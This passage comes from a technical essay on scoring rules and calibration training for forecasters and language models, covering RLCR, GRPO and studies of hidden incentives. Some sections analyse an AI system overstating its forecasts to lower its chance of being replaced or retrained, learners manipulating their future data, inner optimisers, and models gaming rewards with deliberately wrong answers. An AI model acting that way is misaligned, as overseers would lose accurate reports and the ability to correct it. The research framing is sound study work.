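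Economists describe how much someone cares about later rewards with a discount factor, g, between 0 and 1. The forecaster values a reward in the next round at g times the same reward today, a reward two rounds away at g² times, and so on. Raising her report therefore earns her v′(g + g² + g³ + …) per unit, which adds up to gv′/(1 − g). This sum takes the place of e·h′(r) in the formula for outside rewards, so

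r − p = g·v′/((1 − g)·G″(r))

The table applies the formula to the Brier reward, with v′ = 0.002 throughout.

| Discount factor, g | Total weight of later rounds | Distortion, in points | Expected score lost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.00008 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 | 0.0098 |

With g = 0.99, she overstates the chance of rain by almost 10 percentage points to raise each later reward by less than 0.0002. If she believed the chance was 0.01, she would report 0.109. Under the log score, with the same later rewards, she would report only about 0.012.

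The formula assumes that the effect on later rewards never fades. If the effect instead shrinks by a tenth each day, the distortion at g = 0.99 is 0.9 points rather than 9.9, and even a forecaster who didn't discount at all would shift her report by only 1 point. Caring about distant rewards therefore produces a large distortion only if the report's effects also last.

The square-root rule applies if the later rewards depend on crossing a threshold. Suppose a newspaper will keep the forecaster's column only if she reports at least 0.7, and the column is worth 0.0001 per round to her. At g = 0.9 the column's total value is 0.0009, so she would raise her report by up to 3 points to keep it. At g = 0.99 the total value is 0.0099, and she would raise her report by up to 10 points.

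### Trust and replacement

A forecaster can also gain by getting more questions. Clients who like confident answers may come back more often to a forecaster who exaggerates. Whether their extra questions raise her total score depends on where zero lies on the scoring scale, even though the zero point doesn't affect her incentives on a single forecast. Under the Brier reward, another question about an event with a probability of 0.7 adds 0.79 to her expected total. Under the log score, the same question subtracts 0.61, which gives her a reason to discourage repeat clients.

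The prospect of replacement can create a much larger stake. Suppose an AI system expects a reward of 0.79 per round, discounts by 0.99 per round, and would earn nothing after its developer replaced it. Its later rewards are then worth about 78. If each extra percentage point on today's report lowers the chance of replacement by one in 100,000, the report that maximises the system's expected total reward is 3.9 points too high. Retraining could create a similar incentive if the system didn't count its retrained successor's rewards as its own.

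These calculations describe a forecaster that knows its influence and adds up its later rewards. Training does not necessarily produce such a forecaster.

### What different training methods reward

In supervised learning, a model answers questions and the training procedure adjusts it towards the correct answers. When the answers come from an archive, they exist before the model guesses. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021) calls this "postdiction" and gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that learned by guessing the next word of existing texts. Its guesses couldn't change those texts, so training couldn't reward it for influencing them.

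A developer could instead train the model on live forecasts, where today's report can affect tomorrow's question. But a supervised update still uses only the error on the current forecast. On average, it moves the report at the rate G″(r)(p − r), which doesn't include v′, so the update doesn't reinforce the model's influence on later questions.

Reinforcement learning with multi-step returns can credit a report for later rewards in the same episode, the stretch of activity that training treats as one unit. In an episode of eleven forecasts, with no discounting and v′ = 0.002, the ten later rewards favour a first report that is 1 percentage point too high. The last report has no later rewards to influence, so training favours an honest one.

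Training may still fail to find such a small benefit. Raising the first report by one point adds 0.0002 to the total later reward, while chance alone typically moves a single Brier reward by about 0.18 when the event has a probability of 0.7. A system that learns from experience has to detect the benefit amid this noise, whereas a system that calculates its payoffs can exploit even a tiny influence on later rewards as soon as it knows about it.

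Selection among models is a third way for later effects to matter. If a developer runs several forecasters and keeps the ones with the best records, it is more likely to keep a model that made its own later questions easier. This can happen even if the developer never rewarded the model for looking ahead and doesn't know why its record is good.

### Testing for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested which of such training methods keep an incentive "hidden", meaning that the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. The tests used small artificial environments. Auto-induced distributional shift refers to changes that an algorithm causes in its own future data.

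In one test, the learner predicted two random numbers, both with an average of zero, with squared error as its loss. Predicting zero for both was best in any single round. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first was certain to be zero in the next round. Such a prediction raised the expected loss by at least 0.25 in the current round but made the next round easier. With ordinary gradient training, the learner almost never took advantage of this.

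Another test was a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raised it by 1 in the next. An agent would therefore cooperate if its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next round's reward, were above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the factor to zero, which made defecting the intended behaviour, and agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning nearly always defected.

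They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often gave up present reward for later reward in both tests. Larger populations and shorter intervals made this more common.

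Learners came to cooperate even when the procedure compared them after every round by their latest reward alone. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner cooperating now had probably cooperated in the round before, so its latest reward included the benefit of its own past cooperation. Selection could then favour cooperators without taking later rewards into account.

To check this explanation, they used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of zero and no selection among learners. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It mostly repeated its previous move, so it usually received the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0) or for defecting after defection (−0.5). This made defection look no better than cooperation, although defecting always gave a higher reward in the current round. Setting the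 discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore the future.

Krueger and colleagues also rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next learner. This brought cooperation close to its original level, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some small populations.

The rotation did not work well in the third environment, a simulated news service in which a recommender system predicted which type of article each user would click. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained with population-based training caused larger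 changes when accuracy was above 60 per cent and smaller changes when it was below.

The results show that a developer can make a short-sighted learner act for later rewards by changing how training selects models, without changing the score. They don't show how often a real forecaster would find opportunities for influence, because none of the learners gave probability forecasts and the researchers built the opportunities into the environments.

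### Would a predictor learn to look ahead?

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) explains why gradient training on single answers should not teach a neural network to sacrifice one answer to improve later ones. Suppose the network could answer one question slightly worse to make the next one much easier. When it answers the second question well, the update strengthens the parts of the network that produced that answer, but gives no special credit to the parts that made the question easy. The update from the first question weakens those parts because they made the first answer worse.

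The manipulation could survive if the parts of the network that produced it also gave the easy answer. But other parts could learn to give the easy answer without having caused any loss on the first question. Demski compares them to parasites because they take a share of the credit, which may leave the parts responsible for the manipulation with too little to make up for their losses. The rotation in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues works in much the same way, by passing the benefit of one learner's sacrifice to another.

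How training calculates its updates matters too. Backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks, traces each parameter's contribution to the error through the network's own operations. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* points out that this calculation leaves out unintended side effects in the outside world, so training is as likely to remove a useful side effect as to keep it, whereas trial and error would keep it and improve on it.

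Demski also dramatised the question in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in which people argue about whether a prediction machine will start to manipulate the world. A mathematician says that training only moves the machine's answers towards what has happened, whereas reinforcement learning would search for the answers that get the most reward. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events that nobody else expected. Demski does not fully endorse any character's view.

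Readers of *Partial Agency* raised two objections. The first was that a model able to reason might work out that influencing later events would serve its goals, even if training had never rewarded this. The second was that training may find a program that pursues its goal by every available means before it finds one that ignores some of them, because the former may be simpler. Demski agreed that manipulative models might appear in practice for this reason, but expected other models to replace them eventually if training penalised the manipulation.

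His argument also doesn't rule out an inner optimiser, a part of the network that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. If all the updates strengthened one such structure, there might be no parasites that could compete with it. Demski adds that an inner optimiser need not care about the future, but that it could also have longer-term aims and still give short-sighted answers in training.

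The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. The gradient argument is a good reason to think that training on single forecasts does not reward later effects, but it is less reassuring about what a capable model will do if it has acquired goals for other reasons.

### Models that want reward soon

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers models that care about doing well by the standards of their training. Some might seek reward for a single action and others for a whole episode. Both kinds would typically behave the same way, so a developer couldn't tell from ordinary forecasts whether a model would accept a worse score now for more reward later.

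A model that cares too little about later rewards causes a different problem. In *Recursive forecasting* (2026), Arun imagines an AI system whose one-month forecasts are excellent because training scored them against real outcomes. For longer forecasts, training relied on immediate judgements of quality, so its three-month forecasts are polished but unreliable.

The distortion formula gives a similar result if the score arrives late. Suppose immediate approval rises by 0.02 per unit of report. If the Brier reward is also immediate, this distorts the report by 1 percentage point. If the Brier reward comes three rounds later and the forecaster discounts by a factor of 0.5 per round, the reward has an eighth of its original weight, and the distortion grows to 8 percentage points.

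Arun proposes breaking a long forecast into short ones. In August the model predicts the probability it will report in September, in September it predicts the one it will report in October, and so on. Only the last forecast is scored against the event itself. Each earlier forecast is rewarded for matching the next one, so the reward always comes soon after the forecast.

Because the score is nearly flat around the honest report, this scheme has a problem if the model is biased, for example toward optimistic answers. Arun notes that when each forecast allows for the bias in the next, the total bias grows linearly with the number of steps under the Brier score and exponentially under the log score. If the bias shifts a single Brier forecast by 1 percentage point, then over twelve steps a belief of 0.01 becomes a first report of 0.13. The twelve misreports together lose only 0.0012 in expected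 score, whereas a single misreport of 12 points would lose 0.0144.

Under the log score, a bias of the same strength would produce exponential growth, but the first report would be only about 0.013. Arun expects further training to correct the bias because every step produces an error that the developer can observe, though in the Brier example each error is only 1 point.

### When nobody pays the score

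This discussion may overstate the score's importance, since a trained model need not be trying to score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) examines how the objective of a model that has become an optimiser might differ from the loss it was trained on. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that highly capable systems could learn goals that conflict with human interests and keep pursuing them in situations unlike their training.

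After deployment, the model's forecasts usually aren't scored. If it still answers honestly, that may be because training made honest answers habitual, and a habit needn't weaken when the rewards stop. On this view, the formula with g and v′ misdescribes the model, because the model isn't adding up future scores.

The objection weakens the case for expecting a forecaster to manipulate events to improve its score, but it also weakens the scoring rule's assurance of honesty. If a deployed model has a goal that its reports can advance, and no score penalises misreporting, the scoring rule does not limit how far the model distorts those reports. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) suggests that a model that did care about its score might find that seeking reward makes no sense once it is deployed, and that its reflections on this could lead in unpredictable directions.

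Even if the model never pursues its score, flatness matters because it affects what training can correct. Suppose a class of events has a probability of 0.5 and the model has learned to report 0.51. Under the Brier reward, each event that happens pushes the report up in proportion to a gap of 0.49, and each event that doesn't pushes it down in proportion to a gap of 0.51. These pushes mostly cancel, leaving an average push towards 0.5 that is proportional to 0.01, about a fiftieth of the size of a typical individual push.

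Training is therefore subject to the same noise as a check of the forecaster's record, which needs about 9,600 forecasts to detect a one-point bias. Long training on questions with known answers will probably remove a small bias that affects all of a model's forecasts, unless something else rewards that bias. A bias that appears only on a rare kind of question, such as whether the developer should replace the model, could persist unless what the model learns from other questions happens to correct it.

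## What has been found in language models trained with scoring rules?

Suppose a language model answers a trivia question and states 80 per cent confidence in its answer. A program checks the answer against the key and calculates a reward from the result and the stated confidence. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, and the training algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The model is now forecasting whether its own answer is correct, so y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The report r is the stated confidence, and p is the probability that the answer is correct, given the model's information.

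The model chooses the answer it is scored on, so unlike a weather forecaster, it controls the event it is predicting. If the Brier score is the only reward, the model can most easily score well by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its accuracy fell to zero.

### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

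Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds 1 to the reward for a correct answer:

y − (r − y)²

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one earns −r². If the stated confidence is honest, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p² = p²

An answer with a 0.8 chance of being right therefore scores 0.64 on average, and one with a 0.5 chance scores 0.25. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. The same rule, with G(p) = p², favoured a bank run in the earlier example. It gives the forecaster a stake in the event, which was dangerous there but is useful here because the event is a correct answer.

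Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They also trained a version on 15,000 maths problems. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two figures, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

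| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Training with the correctness reward reduced the model's calibration error on HotpotQA because more of its answers were right, not because it stated lower confidence. If the whole error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence rose from about 93 per cent before training to about 100 per cent after it.

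RLCR generalised only partly. For models trained on HotpotQA, the average calibration error on six other datasets was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.21 after RLCR. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered the error on HotpotQA only to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for correctness-only training.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence, but the reward accounts for most of the improvement. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error on HotpotQA was 0.09. The correctness-only model's error was 0.37, and adding the analysis reduced it only to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

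### When a wrong answer earns more

The result depends on using the Brier score and on how much weight it gets. If the log score replaces the Brier term, an honest answer earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.5 that is −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Doubling the Brier term gives the honest answer an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is also less than 0 for every p between 0 and 0.5.

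| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness plus doubled Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

To avoid the problem, a correct answer must never earn less than a wrong answer with the same stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.1, RLCR gives 0.19 for a correct answer and −0.01 for a wrong one. With the doubled Brier term, the correct answer gets −0.62 and the wrong one −0.02. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough correctness reward meets this condition for any bounded proper rule, but no finite reward is large enough for the log score, because its penalties have no limit.

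In a simple guessing task, the model saw up to five random draws from five options and predicted the next one. The log version soon gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration and no correct answers. The Brier version was right 34 per cent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the log version answered 59.5 per cent of questions correctly.

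Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found a more selective version of the problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed, and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
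| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which fits the theory that deliberately wrong answers increase the reward only when p is low. On one set of maths problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero. On another, the doubled Brier term had almost no effect, and the log score lowered accuracy on hard problems from 32 to 27 per cent. So a model doesn't always learn the behaviour its reward favours, and Tan and colleagues don't establish when it does.

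Training can also avoid the problem if the answer is settled before the confidence is scored. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answer a question and then state a confidence from 0 to 10. They rewarded the confidence with a log score, capped to avoid infinite penalties, and trained the model only on the part of its output that stated the confidence. The model therefore could not raise its reward by changing the answer.

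On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 with training, and accuracy stayed at 63.1 per cent. The same trained model's error on medical exam questions fell from 0.448 to 0.115. Its error on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, did not improve (0.282 before training and 0.293 after).

### Ignorance, miscalibration and incentives

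A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model's confidence can help a reader decide which answers to check. If the model gets 60 per cent of its answers right and always states a confidence of 60 per cent, its calibration error is zero, but its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. One of the models that Damani and colleagues trained for comparison was close to this case, with a calibration error of 0.08. Its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 53 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The figure would be 50 per cent by chance, and it was 69 per cent for RLCR.

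A model's internal activity can also contain more information about its errors than its stated confidence does. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to predict which of Llama 3's answers were right. The probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the untrained model's stated confidence. A lack of information therefore can't fully explain why the model's stated confidence was poor.

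In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate a lack of evidence from poor use of it in forecasting. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and forecast 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket. The model forecast each event on several dates before its outcome was known and received a Brier reward for each forecast. Its average penalty on new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better.

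To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues collected the articles the model found before and after training, and gave each set to several models that could not search for more. These models' penalties were 0.011 to 0.016 lower with the articles found after training than with the earlier ones. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

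Like a calibration check, this comparison can't distinguish an honest mistake from a misreport. A researcher can identify an incentive only by varying it and checking whether the reports change.

### Reward models that favour confidence

The clearest evidence of a competing incentive comes from preference training, in which people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of the same response and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher score, even for responses that people had originally rejected. Language models also stated confidences mostly near the top of the scale after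 preference training, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the range.

These results show the direction of the incentive but not the slope needed for the distortion formula, because Leng and colleagues counted which copy the reward model preferred. Ordinary preference training also includes no scoring rule for the stated confidence. Without the curvature of such a rule, even a slight preference for confidence favours reporting the top of the scale.

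Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. One retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that people had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. This reduced Llama 3's calibration error on grade-school maths by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training. The other added a multiple of (confidence − 0.5) to the reward, with a positive multiplier for responses better than the recent average and a negative one for worse responses. Because this adjustment is linear in stated confidence, a model maximises it by reporting 0 or 1, as it would if scored by absolute error.

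In a later test by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, neither remedy much improved Llama 3's calibration on TriviaQA. The calibration error was 0.33 with one remedy, 0.36 with the other and 0.35 with neither.

### How hard training pushes near the honest report

RLCR uses a Brier reward, so when a model's stated confidence r is above the true probability p that its answer is correct, raising r further lowers the expected reward at a rate of 2(r − p). That rate shrinks to zero as r approaches p. If raters add 0.02r to the reward, their bonus grows at a constant rate of 0.02, however close r is to p.

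| Overstatement | Downward push from RLCR | Upward push from raters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 5 points | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1 point | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training would therefore remove most of a large overstatement but leave the confidence 1 point too high, as the distortion formula predicts. The large improvements from RLCR don't rule out a small competing incentive. An outside reward of only 0.06 times the confidence would cause a uniform overstatement of 3 points, which would produce the calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA. But noise or unfinished training could leave an error of the same size without any outside reward.

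Experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that the strength of the incentive to report honestly matters. They compared several strictly proper rewards. One, which they call Overconfidence-1000, has a curvature of about 0.34 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.19 at 0.9, compared with 2 for RLCR. On maths problems, the model trained with this rule was only slightly less overconfident than one trained for correctness alone, while the RLCR model was well calibrated. Other datasets and models showed similar trends, except for one model that often failed to format its answers correctly. Some other pressure may have opposed the weak rule, or the model may have needed more training.

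None of these studies added a small reward for stated confidence to a proper score and measured how far the reports moved as the reward's size changed. Tan and colleagues varied the score, and Leng and colleagues studied an outside reward without a proper score to counteract it. A direct test could add 0, 0.02 or 0.1 times the stated confidence to the RLCR reward. By the formula, the two larger amounts should raise the reports by 1 and 5 percentage points. The researchers would need to repeat each training run several times, because a 1-point shift could be smaller than the variation between runs.

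Apart from GLM-4.5-Air, the models trained in these studies had at most about 9 billion parameters. The studies that used a proper score trained their models on questions with known answers or outcomes. These studies don't show how a much larger model would state its confidence on questions where nobody can check the answer.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), can remove a proper scoring rule's incentive to report honest probabilities. GRPO generates a group of responses to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Of these two steps, only the division can change which report training favours.

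Suppose the model forecasts an event, and the reports in a group lie close together around r. If the event happens, a slightly higher report gains at the rate (1 − r)G″(r), and the spread of rewards is proportional to the same quantity. If it doesn't happen, both the loss and the spread are proportional to rG″(r). Dividing the rewards by their spread cancels these factors, so the upward push on the report when the event happens is as strong as the downward push when it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the average push is proportional to 2p − 1, whatever the value of r.

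For an event with a probability of 0.6, that push is always upward, so the report keeps rising towards 1. In this limit, dividing by the spread turns every smooth proper rule into the absolute-error rule.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this in a simulation with 20 categories of event. A very simple model trained by GRPO with the log score learned to report 0.01, the lowest value available, for categories with a probability below 0.5, and 0.99, the highest, for those above. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 67 and 68 per cent, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

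Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to events with more than two outcomes, where the division can make reports either too extreme or too cautious. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using either the Brier score or the log score as the reward. Under either reward, the division made the forecasts too extreme and worsened both scores, while accuracy again hardly changed.

The cancellation is not exact when a group contains both correct and wrong answers to the same question, as it often does in RLCR. Damani and colleagues left out the division, as did *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trained forecasters with Brier rewards. That paper argues that the division shrinks the rare, large penalties for confident mistakes, and that the model needs those penalties to learn calibration. The division can also distort other rewards. *When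 Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a bonus for diverse answers and found that the division shifted the mix of answers that training settled on by up to 0.19.

Dividing by the spread also makes the overall size of the reward irrelevant. If a developer multiplies the total reward by ten, the differences between responses and their standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the update stays essentially the same. To outweigh an outside incentive, she would have to multiply the score without multiplying that incentive. With a reward like RLCR's, she would also have to raise the correctness reward in proportion, because if she multiplied only the Brier term by ten, a deliberately wrong answer would earn more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right was below 0.9.

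## Do larger or steeper scoring rules help?

If a developer multiplies the score by k and leaves the competing reward unchanged, the curvature G″ is also multiplied by k. By the distortion formula, an outside reward that rises linearly with the report then moves the report only 1/k as far. A bonus B for reaching a threshold can move a report by up to about √(2B/G″), so multiplying the score by k divides this maximum shift by only √k. Under the Brier reward, a bonus of 0.01 can move a report by up to 10 percentage points, and the developer has to multiply the score by 100 to reduce that to 1 point.

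Both improvements depend on the competing reward staying the same size. When a forecast changes the probability of its own event, the error is f′(r)·G′(r)/G″(r). Multiplying the score by k multiplies both G′ and G″ by k, so the error doesn't change. The error also stays the same when the forecaster is trying to raise her later scores, because those are multiplied by k too. The table shows distortions under the Brier reward, in percentage points, for examples from earlier sections: the umbrella contract with e = 0.1, a threshold bonus of 0.01, the theatre forecast with an influence slope of 0.1, and the reservoir forecasts with a discount factor of 0.9.

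| Score multiplied by | Umbrella contract | Threshold bonus (largest shift) | Theatre | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.9 |

A larger score can even make the theatre forecast worse. With the ordinary Brier reward, the forecaster gains 0.0005 by exaggerating the theatre's chances, so a forecaster willing to give up 0.001 to avoid misreporting stays honest. If the developer multiplies the score by 100, the gain becomes 0.05 and the same forecaster exaggerates. Under the umbrella contract, by contrast, the same multiplication reduces the net gain from misreporting from 0.0025 to 0.000025.

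Larger scoring payments also cost more. In the flood-barrier example from Wüthrich and colleagues, 20 experts with ties to the construction company cost the city an extra $6 million. Doubling the $5 million budget for paying them would halve the overstatement, saving the city $3 million on barriers but committing up to another $5 million to forecasts. Larger payments can also make risk-averse people hedge more, and a developer who gives the score too much weight in training can end up rewarding deliberately wrong answers.

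A developer could instead weight earlier and later scores differently. Suppose the reservoir forecaster has a discount factor of 0.99, which distorts her first report by 9.9 points. If each score counts for half as much as the one before it, the distortion falls to 0.1 points, because she now has little to gain from later scores. But the eleventh score then counts for less than a thousandth as much as the first. An outside reward of 0.001 per unit of report would move the first report by 0.05 points and the eleventh by about 51 points.

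### A limited supply of curvature

If the score has a ceiling, the designer can't multiply it freely and has to change its shape instead. When the rewards for both outcomes lie between 0 and 1, their difference, which is the slope G′(r), lies between −1 and 1. The slope can therefore rise by at most 2 as the report goes from 0 to 1, so the average curvature is at most 2.

The Brier reward uses all the available curvature and spreads it evenly across beliefs, so a rule that curves more sharply at some beliefs has to curve less at others. For example, suppose a developer limits reports to between 0.01 and 0.99 and rescales the log score to run from 0 to 1 over that range. An outside reward of 0.02 times the report then produces the following distortions, in percentage points.

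| Belief | Brier reward | Rescaled log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Without the rescaling, a forecaster whose belief is 0.5 shifts its report by only half a point under the log score. Part of the log score's apparent resistance to outside rewards therefore comes from its larger range of scores. After rescaling, it still protects forecasts of rare and near-certain events better, but it protects those in the middle less well.

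When the outside reward rises at a constant rate with the report, no rule with scores between 0 and 1 can have a noticeably smaller worst-case distortion than the Brier reward. A designer who knows that the outside reward always pushes reports upwards can remove curvature at the very lowest reports, because no forecaster will make them. With e = 0.1, the worst distortion is 5 percentage points, and this change reduces it by only about 0.01 percentage points.

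*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) applies the same limit on slopes to people who use forecasts to choose between actions with payoffs from 0 to 1. It includes a theorem from earlier work that bounds the expected loss under any such curve in terms of losses under V-shaped curves, which are straight except for one kink. Under the threshold weighting described earlier, a V puts all the weight on one threshold. A designer who reshapes a rule divides a limited weight among possible thresholds, and can put much of it on one that matters.

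### A kink at a known threshold

Suppose a user acts whenever the reported probability is at least 0.5, and the forecaster gets a bonus of 0.01 if the user acts. Under the Brier reward, she will report 0.5 whenever her belief is between 0.4 and 0.5. Now suppose her score is half the Brier reward plus half the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome she rated more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. The combined score still lies between 0 and 1, but the slope of G jumps by 1 at 0.5.

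If her belief is d below 0.5 and she reports 0.5, she loses d²/2 from the Brier half. She has also called the less likely outcome more likely, which lowers her chance of earning the zero-one score by 2d and costs her d. Her total loss is

d + d²/2

This exceeds the bonus once d is above about 0.00995, so the largest misreport falls from 10 points to 1. The loss is nearly proportional to d, so a bonus of 0.0001 would move her report by at most a hundredth of a point, compared with 1 point under the Brier reward.

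The score and the user must treat a report of exactly 0.5 the same way. If the user acts on that report but the score counts it as a prediction that the event won't happen, the forecaster can collect the bonus without crossing the kink. She would then misreport by up to 14 points.

The mixture has half the Brier reward's curvature everywhere except at the kink, so it protects less against other incentives. The table compares the two rules, again in percentage points.

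| Situation | Brier reward | Half Brier, half zero-one |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.01 at a threshold of 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Bonus of 0.01 at a threshold of 0.7 | 10 | 14 |
| Outside reward of 0.02 times the report, belief 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Theatre forecast, influence slope 0.1 | 2.25 | 7.9 |

The theatre forecast is the worst affected because the kink also increases the forecaster's stake in the event. At a report of 0.7, her reward under the mixture is 0.7 higher if the theatre opens than if it doesn't, compared with 0.4 higher under the Brier reward. The mixture also has only half the Brier reward's curvature, so it does less to discourage her from shifting her report.

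Total curvature is limited, so several thresholds have to share it. If ten users have ten different thresholds, the slope can jump by an average of at most 0.2 at each, even if the designer leaves no curvature anywhere else. A bonus of 0.01 at one of them could then move a report by 5 percentage points. Protecting a threshold away from 0.5 also leaves less curvature for the rest of the scale. A jump of 1 at 0.5 leaves room for an even curvature of 1 elsewhere, but a jump of 1 at 0.3 leaves room for only 0.6, because any more would make the reward for events that happen vary by more than 1.

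The mayor, whose threshold is 0.3, could create a kink there by sharing her costs ($10,000 if it rains at the park, $3,000 for the hall) with the forecaster. Suppose she deducts 1 per cent of her eventual cost from the forecaster's pay. If the forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.25 but gets the mayor to book the hall, her expected cost rises from $2,500 to $3,000 and the forecaster loses $5 on average. A $5 kickback could therefore move the forecast by at most 5 points. This deduction alone gives the forecaster no reason to distinguish 0.05 from 0.25, so the mayor would still need to add some Brier reward if she wanted the actual probability.

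Boutilier develops the general version of this idea, called local robustness. Suppose a forecaster reports a number on the boundary between two decisions. The rule is locally robust at that boundary if she loses at least m for each unit of distance between her report and her belief, whenever her belief is within some set distance of the boundary. If her belief is further away, convexity ensures that she loses at least as much by crossing the boundary, so the designer needs the extra penalty only for beliefs near it.

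The mayor's expected loss grows by as much as $100 for each percentage point the forecaster can shift its report to cross the threshold. To keep that loss below $100, she must make it unprofitable for the forecaster to cross from more than 1 point away. If the forecaster can gain at most 0.01 by changing the decision, a penalty of 1 per unit of distance between its report and its belief is enough, because a 1-point misreport then lowers its score by 0.01.

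An earlier condition in Boutilier's paper requires such a penalty for every report and every belief, but flatness makes this impossible for any proper rule. The limits on misreporting derived from this condition, 2δ/m and δ/m, therefore do not apply to any actual rule. The paper's square-root limits are still valid because they need only a minimum curvature.

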